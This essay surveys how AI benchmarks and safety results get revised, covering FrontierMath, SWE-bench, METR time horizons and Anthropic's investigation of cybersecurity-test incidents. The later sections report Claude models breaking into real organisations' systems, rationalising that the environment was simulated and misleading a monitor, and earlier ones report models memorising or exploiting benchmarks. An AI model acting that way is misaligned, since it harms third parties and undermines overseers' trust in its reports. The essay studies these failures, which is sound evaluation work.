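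Reviewers plausibly catch few of these errors. Epoch describes the errors as small but critical, and a small error is easy to overlook in a problem that takes hours to solve. For example, a reviewer who knows what the author meant may not notice that the question leaves out a condition.

The 2% figure had a different weakness. It counted only the uncorrected errors that Epoch knew about, so it depended on how hard anyone had looked for errors.

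AI models also became much better at checking problems. In October 2025 the best single run solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, and by June 2026 the best model could solve most of them. A model that can't solve a problem is of limited use in finding a subtle fault in it. OpenAI similarly says that flaws in programming benchmarks have become easier to detect because models can inspect prompts, tests and attempted solutions in far more depth. Part of the gap may also come from Epoch applying a stricter standard in 2026 than at release.

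### Using scores to find bad questions

Researchers at Stanford developed a way to flag potentially faulty items without reading them. They nicknamed the faults "fantastic bugs". They start with a table that has one row per model and one column per item, and mark each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. They then calculate three statistics. Two measure whether models that pass one item also tend to pass another. The third, the item-total correlation, measures whether models that pass an item also tend to do well on the whole benchmark.

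If a benchmark measures a single ability and its average score captures that ability, the correlation between passing an item and the total score should be zero or positive for every item. A negative correlation means that models that do better on the rest of the test tend to do worse on that item. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a benchmark, and the three weakest pass an item that the two strongest fail. The correlation is −0.87, so a reviewer should read the item. The answer key may contain a common mistake that only the strongest models avoid.

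A negative correlation doesn't prove that an item is faulty. If a benchmark mixes algebra with French vocabulary, a sound French item could have a negative correlation because the models that are best at algebra happen to be worse at French. The method also can't flag an item that every model fails, because scores that are all zero have no variation and their correlation with anything is undefined. On a benchmark as hard as FrontierMath was in 2025, that would have excluded many of the items that most needed checking.

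Stanford AI Lab therefore adds a second filter, in which a language model reads the question, the official answer and several models' responses, and judges whether the item is valid. Human experts then review its judgments. The responses are particularly useful for finding grading faults, which can't be seen from the question and answer key alone. In one example, the grader would accept "4" but not "$4.00".

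The researchers tested the statistical flags on nine benchmarks. Precision was highest on one where experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items (84%) were invalid. Precision measures how much of the reviewers' time was spent on real faults, but not how many faults the flags missed. The researchers measured missed faults on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark in which people had already marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Each statistic found many of these early in its ranking and then found few more. Different statistics found different faults, so it is sensible to use several together.

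The language-model filter did better on a smaller test. Human inspectors found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, about 28 of which had grading faults. OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision. That result probably won't carry over to research-level mathematics, because o1 could easily solve the grade-school problems itself.

The share of faulty items in a benchmark is not enough to tell whether its ranking is reliable. After the researchers revised GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. FrontierMath had a far higher share of faulty items, yet its rankings barely changed. A fault that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. But a grader that rejects an answer format one model uses often can lower that model's rank sharply, especially on an easy benchmark where most scores are close together. Stanford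 HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that faults can promote weaker models as well as penalise better ones.

### Two audits of programming benchmarks

OpenAI audited two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming repairs. In both, a model gets a problem description and the surrounding code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests.

The older version, SWE-bench Verified, itself came from an audit. In 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI then picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

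The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

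The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the full share may be higher because the audit didn't cover 362 of the problems. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately have scored above 83.6%, so the stall just above 80% was probably weak evidence about the models' abilities.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited that benchmark too. An automated filter reviewed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

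The researcher counted 86 of the 286 flags as false alarms, and the engineers counted 37. Those 37 tasks were probably disputed rather than clearly sound, because "not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. Neither count includes faults among the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

### Why checking only failures can't lower a score

Auditors who examine only a model's failures are choosing which items to check based on the outcome. They can credit correct answers that the grader rejected, or remove impossible items from the total, but they never see answers that passed but shouldn't have.

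For example, suppose a model passes 400 of 500 programming tasks, or 80%. Auditors read the 100 failures and remove 82 impossible tasks, which raises the score to 400 out of 418, or 96%. But 60 of the 400 passes were incomplete fixes that the tests were too weak to catch. With proper tests, the model would have scored 340 out of 418, or 81%. Because the auditors checked only the failures, they replaced a score that was about 1 point too low with one that is 14 points too high.

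Removing the same items can still lower another model's score if that model did better on them than on the rest. This is unusual when the auditors chose items that most models fail.

The published audits differ in how far they could have caught errors in a model's favour:

| Audit | Items people examined | Could it reveal undeserved passes? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 138 that o3 often failed | Hardly, though OpenAI checked separately for memorised answers |
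| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) | 286 that a filter flagged, partly from failed attempts | Yes, reviewers looked for tests that were too weak |
| FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | Problems across all four tiers | Yes, but exact answers make them rare |
| GSM8K (Stanford AI Lab) | Items with odd patterns of passes and failures | Yes, if the pattern of passes is odd |
| BIRD (*SALUS*) | 200 chosen at random | Yes |

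The rise in FrontierMath scores does not indicate a biased audit, because when answers are exact and hard to guess, a faulty problem nearly always makes a model lose a point it should have received. A model could gain a point from a faulty problem only by matching a wrong official answer, perhaps by making the same mistake as the problem's author.

The largest published corrections are harder to judge. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) asked physicists to review the problems, official solutions and model answers in six physics benchmarks. Most of the audited answers first marked incorrect had been marked that way because of faults in the benchmark rather than mistakes in physics. After experts corrected or excluded the faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2%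 on CMT-Benchmark. It seems clear that the original scores were far too low. But the corrected scores would be too high if the physicists checked answers marked correct less closely than those marked incorrect, for example by accepting a right final answer reached through wrong reasoning.

A random sample avoids this problem because it includes passes and failures in proportion. The BIRD sample gives an error rate of 34% for the whole benchmark, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 41%. If a random sample is too much work, auditors can add some passes to the failures they plan to read. Even if they read 50 random passes and find nothing wrong, up to about 6% of all passes could still be undeserved. For a model with 400 passes on a 500-item benchmark, that is 24 items, or almost 5 percentage points of its score.

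### Passes that a model didn't earn

The most suspicious passes are on items that should be impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that such a parameter had been added around version 4.1 of Django, the software being fixed. The model's training data had apparently included information about the real fix.

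OpenAI then searched for the same problem in other companies' models. For each task, GPT-5 received the official fix and had 15 turns to try to elicit details that another model could know only if it had seen the task before. A judge model rated the responses, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the official fix or exact wording from some tasks. This shows that they had seen those tasks, but not how many of their passes depended on having seen them, since a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out.

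Passes like these make it harder to correct a score. Removing the 31 tasks would remove the visible evidence of memorisation but leave any memorised answers to the other tasks in the score. It would be better to keep a few impossible items as traps, and to read the model's other passes if it passes one of them.

Weak tests also cause undeserved passes. In SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks (about 69). The agent review found this fault in only 4.1% (about 30), the largest disagreement between the two reviews. A test that accepts bad fixes is probably harder to notice than one that rejects a good fix, because reviewers can read the rejected fix but have to think of a bad fix that would pass.

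Judging by the benchmark's scores, undeserved passes were common. The best model had passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, at least 105 were. Weak tests can't explain all of these passes on either count, so the model must also have passed some tasks whose main fault was a test that was too strict or a description that was incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code, which is a real skill, or remembered it. Only the transcripts could help show which it did.

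Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting its environment. Anthropic found that Claude did this by reading the history of earlier attempts. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found "a creative way to break" Epoch's board-game benchmark. In the same newsletter, Epoch announced Benchmark Reviews, a programme to audit AI benchmarks and publish information about their quality.

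A stricter grader prevents some undeserved passes but can't correct a faulty question. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a later set of 68 mathematics problems for which models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs automatically. An invalid proof has almost no chance of passing. But each problem must first be translated into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, a model can pass by proving a different statement. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems. Epoch used AI to translate the other 18 and warns that these translations may still contain errors, although they have passed its initial review.

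## Revising a scale when the tasks are sound but the measure is disputed

Even when every question in a benchmark is sound, people can disagree about the score calculated from the answers. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

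METR plots models' time horizons against their release dates, and the chart has become some of the best-known evidence of how fast AI is improving. METR also publishes its code and data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so outsiders have been able to recalculate the results. Critics dispute how long the tasks take people, how to fit a curve to the results, and whether readers interpret the horizon correctly.

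### From passes and failures to hours

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula is simpler when written as odds:

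*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^β

When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies that β is about 0.6. On a one-hour task, the model's odds of success are 12^0.6, or about 4.4 to 1, an 82% chance. On a 48-hour task, its chance is about 30%, but this is an extrapolation because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% horizon isn't independent evidence for the 50% horizon.

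### How long the tasks take people

METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks under timed conditions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If nobody succeeds, someone familiar with the task estimates how long it should take. METR relies on these estimates most for the long tasks that matter most for the strongest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

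Alexander Barry examined the errors in these times in a research note for METR (2026). About 80% of the times from individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. With that much noise, the tasks that look longest are probably shorter than they look, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Barry's rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but he couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

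Counting only successful attempts causes an error in the opposite direction, because people who would have needed a long time are more likely to fail or give up. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimated 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

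The trend can be this stable because an error of the same proportion on every task doesn't affect it. If METR's human times are all half as long as they should be, every horizon is half its true value, but horizons still double at the same rate. The rate changes only if the proportion depends on the length of the task. Suppose METR is right about one-minute tasks, but its eight-hour tasks really take 16 hours. Models whose horizons seem to have grown from one minute to eight hours have really reached 16 hours, which is 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9. The true doubling time would then be 10% shorter than METR's.

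ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error. If stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. So far, the trend has been shown to be robust only to the errors that people have been able to test.

### Fitting the curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Its software had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. According to Barry, removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

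Barry also found that better performance can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon, which is an internal contradiction in the method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve has to become shallower to fit those failures. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

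Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most results fell within METR's confidence intervals, but those intervals were so wide that this is only mildly reassuring. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. For example, leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of them.

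In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data instead. It was close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks were about equally hard for AI models however long they took people.

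In the flat stretch, a small gain in ability moves the 50% point a long way. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase. The new curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than a logistic curve on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves and the logistic curve nearly coincided, so the correction matters more for the history of AI progress than for estimates of the best recent models.

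Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, the rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore rank and space the models well even where "minutes" is the wrong unit. Gregory Lewis argues more broadly in *General capability* that no scale of general capability has a sound vertical axis, because the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions.

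A good fit to past results doesn't make a model's forecasts reliable. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable models that described the existing data equally well but produced very different forecasts.

### What METR changed between versions

The first version, released in March 2025, had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It removed or updated tasks mainly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat. METR also increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, because there were few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. METR also replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect, which AISI develops.

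The new version moved older and newer models in different directions:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models were now rated lower and newer ones higher, so progress looked faster, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis makes the large drops for GPT-4 look less dramatic, because all four GPT-4 figures lie in the flat stretch, where a small difference in measured ability can halve a horizon.

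METR checked how much of this came from the new software by running some models on the same tasks in both systems. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, and two other models' horizons also barely changed. METR concluded that the new tasks and chance explained most of the differences. It had no strict rule for selecting tasks and thinks the new ones probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. So the 131-day figure partly measures something different from the 165-day figure and isn't simply a correction of it.

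The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is weaker support than it seems because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trend lines used the same early estimates. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) also counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs common to both versions, and warns against treating the versions as independent replications. The finding of rapid exponential growth survived, but it is uncertain whether the recent doubling time is nearer four months or six.

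Version 1.1 soon became too easy as well. In its February progress report (2026), METR already called for new tasks because most tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. By spring, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of about 17 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend held for tasks whose results a program can check, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse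 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update gives little support for extending the exponential trend to all intellectual work.

### What the hours mean

In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, corrected the common misreading that a 12-hour horizon means a model can work alone for 12 hours. The hours describe how long the work would take a person, and the model might finish in minutes. The model also fails half the time on tasks of that length in METR's own collection, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean it can do any 12-hour job, or do one reliably.

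Whether the horizon measures "software engineering ability" is a question of construct validity. Nguyen and Fithian ask whether human time predicts how hard a task is for AI, and whether a given increase means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Human time predicts this difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but poorly among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. It does much worse in some other fields. When METR tried the method on video understanding, human time correlated only weakly with AI success. In a field where human time is a poor predictor of difficulty, even a correctly calculated time horizon is not a sound measure of ability.

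Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real work, which many critics doubt. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly on cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. Passing one or two more of these tasks could raise a model's horizon significantly. Supporters reply that other benchmarks show similar trends. Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique *Against the METR Graph*, answers in a comment on the news site Transformer that those benchmarks have the same weaknesses, including guesses about how long tasks take humans and models trained for the tests. If he is right, their similar trends add little independent support for METR's.

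*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on METR's scale with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence against using the chart to predict how much office work a model can take over, but much weaker evidence of an error in METR's measurements. Naam's projections were converted from a different capability index, and company work differs from METR's self-contained tasks, so both sets of figures could be accurate.

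### The trial that found AI slowed programmers down

METR also measures how much AI helps people, and for that work it had to change the experiment itself. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had believed AI was speeding them up.

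Random assignment made this fairly good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these developers down on these tasks, although the interval came close to zero. It was also good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. It couldn't show that AI slows programmers in general, since the participants knew their projects extremely well. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, found the narrow result plausible but worried that readers would generalize it.

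METR repeated the trial in late 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

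Random assignment can't fix this, because it happens only after developers have decided which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back 40 of the tasks where AI helps, only 10 of the remaining 60 benefit, and even a perfectly run trial would show a saving of about 8%. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, but that the trial couldn't show by how much.

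METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a different design. Every participant had eight hours to work on the same task, which was to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

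The new design largely removes the selection problem that ruined the follow-up, since nobody chooses the task or has to work without AI. But it compares two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than with no AI, and its 1.8 can't confirm or overturn the original 19%. It also uses only one task, and Barry had noted that Opus 4.6 seemed particularly good at optimisation problems. METR would need many fixed tasks to estimate how much AI speeds up research generally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to judge that speedup at one company.

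### Reasons that don't mention the answer

A revision is well founded if someone can state the reason for it without mentioning which way it moves the result. METR's change to its curve fitting meets this condition. The penalty it removed had made the curves too shallow for no good reason, and that would have been a mistake whatever the effect on the horizons. The penalty had tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so removing it didn't favour one side.

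The redesign of the productivity trial also passes this test, because developers holding back tasks is a reason to change the experiment whether or not AI helps. Disbelief that AI could slow people down would have been a reason to look for a fault, but not to replace the method.

People can have a good reason for a revision even when they know which way it will move the answer. The harder problem is that they often have several good reasons to choose from. Barry tried eleven alternative curves, and an analyst who wanted a lower horizon for Opus 4.6 could have picked one that produced it and defended the choice without mentioning the result. It is safer to choose the curve that best predicts results on tasks left out of the fitting, as Barry and later Nguyen and Fithian did, because that standard doesn't depend on the size of the horizon.

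METR's new tasks show the same gap. METR said it added them because strong models needed harder tests, and didn't mention the trend. But that reason didn't determine which 73 tasks to add, and the choice helped to shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. There would have been less reason for doubt if METR had fixed a written selection rule before anyone ran the models.

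## Deciding whether a safety result reflects the test or the model

METR and its critics disagree about how to turn passes and failures into a number. In a dispute over a safety result, people may agree on what the model did but disagree about why. A model that breaks the rules in a test might have a dangerous tendency, or the test might be so badly designed that even a careful model would break them.

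A harmful result can reflect faults in both the test and the model. Investigators can ask what the same model would have done in a better test, and what a better-behaved model would have done in the same test. If either change alone would have prevented the harm, both the test and the model were at fault, so finding a fault in the test doesn't rule out a fault in the model. OPERA's physicists had an easier problem, because once they corrected for the cable and the clock, there was no excess neutrino speed to explain.

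### Anthropic's first diagnosis

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told them in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

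Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models had some reason to think everything they found was simulated. Cybersecurity tests often include realistic details, so realism wouldn't prove that a target was real. None of the models pursued a goal of its own, and the newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real.

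The same report contained evidence against this diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system belonged to a real company. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

The diagnosis depended on what the models believed, which Anthropic had inferred from what they wrote. It was also the more convenient diagnosis, since a company can fix a network setting much more easily than a model's tendencies. That was a good reason to check again, though it doesn't show that anyone was biased.

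Anthropic changed its view in two steps. On 31 August, it announced an in-depth analysis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company as now blaming "two alignment issues" as well as poor operational security. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

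The September report describes the two issues as biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could do harm). Anthropic added these issues as a second cause of the incidents, but it still thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### A search that missed a batch

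For the July report, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and it was in a hurry. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside party's system in January 2026.

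The incidents had happened because people were wrong about which tests could reach the internet, so what they believed about internet access was a poor guide to where to look. Anthropic's second search covered far more transcripts, roughly 481 million, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It scanned the text for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

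Finding all four incidents tests the search against known answers, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the second search also knew beforehand what those four looked like.

Another reason for caution is that a model's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer as well as a human one. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it was misled by Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated. Without the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

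### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic's main method was still to read the models' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works. After Mythos 5 reached the internet, its reasoning treated what it found as part of a simulation for 72% of actions, didn't address whether it was real for 27%, and clearly identified signs of the real internet for only 1%. In five places, the reasoning noted that the next step would work whether or not the environment was real, though the model wasn't considering anything harmful at those moments.

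These figures describe what the model wrote, but a model doesn't write down everything that affects its behaviour. A written justification can also come after a decision instead of leading to it.

Investigators can question the model directly by cutting off a transcript at some point, inserting a question as if a person had interrupted the test, and collecting many answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, only about 15% did, even though the model had kept seeing evidence that the internet was real.

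The answers depend heavily on the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had authorisation to attack the real company. When investigators asked who had given it that authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had none. The more specific questions may have brought out something the model already knew, or the model may have agreed with what the questioner obviously thought.

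Follow-up questions expose contradictions better than they establish what a model believed when it acted. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or scaled down its plan.

### Showing the evidence without the context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet at all, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of tool output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, compared with the 1% above during the incident. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model's situation had biased its reading.

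The gap between the original model's comments and the copies' answers is real, but it probably overstates the bias. The copies were asked directly about every output, while the original model commented only when it chose to. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt that ruled out internet access, which gave the original model good reason to suspect that even a convincing website was fake.

Still, the belief that the internet isn't real should weaken as evidence against it accumulates. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the internet being real, and each independent piece of evidence is twice as likely if it is real. Ten pieces would bring the odds to about even. The actual evidence wasn't fully independent, since one very good replica would explain all of it, but Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests to rule out a replica.

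The internal research model did run such tests, so the comparison is fairer. While deliberating about whether the internet was real, it classified 31% of the evidence as suggesting that it was. Separate copies classified 66% of the same evidence that way. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the deliberation, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

### Changing one thing and running it again

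Reruns test what a model does instead of what it writes about itself. Investigators pick a point in the transcript, edit something just before it, and let the model continue many times, with another model simulating the computers' responses. If a belief was driving the behaviour, changing the evidence for that belief should change the behaviour. Anthropic got very different results for the three models:

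| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but carried on about as often (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the same route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
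| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of reruns instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Acted against it in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's message forbidding access | Always stopped |
| Research model | Offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty | Always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

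The Mythos 5 results are strong evidence against the July diagnosis. If the model had attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, it should have attacked less when it wrote that the internet might be real, but only an unambiguous statement made a difference. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, and its behaviour depended on permission instead, so a single explanation was unlikely to fit all three incidents.

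Reruns also weakened the July report's most encouraging finding, that the newest model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran that model from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result was lucky. But the last row of the table suggests that the test was also at fault. The model's intended target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, which left the model with an impossible task and no way to abandon it. When the model was given a way to abandon the task, it caused no harm.

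A line inserted into an edited transcript may look out of place. The model also inherits all the earlier steps, including any harmful ones, which may make it more likely to continue. Anthropic measured this effect with a reminder about which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A rerun that begins in the middle of an attack can therefore overestimate how often the model would start one.

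### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also studied the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Another tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. It found matches for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

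Both results suggest that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive. The first tool sometimes produces false descriptions. Its description of a model as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the argument the model is openly writing. The 19% figure would also be more informative alongside the rate for tests that really were simulated.

Anthropic's researchers trust written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because people have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is strange given what happened in July. The researchers also say they have the most confidence in comparisons between conditions. This is better justified, because AI graders classified most of the data, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort a single percentage much more than the difference between two.

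### Rebuilding the scenario

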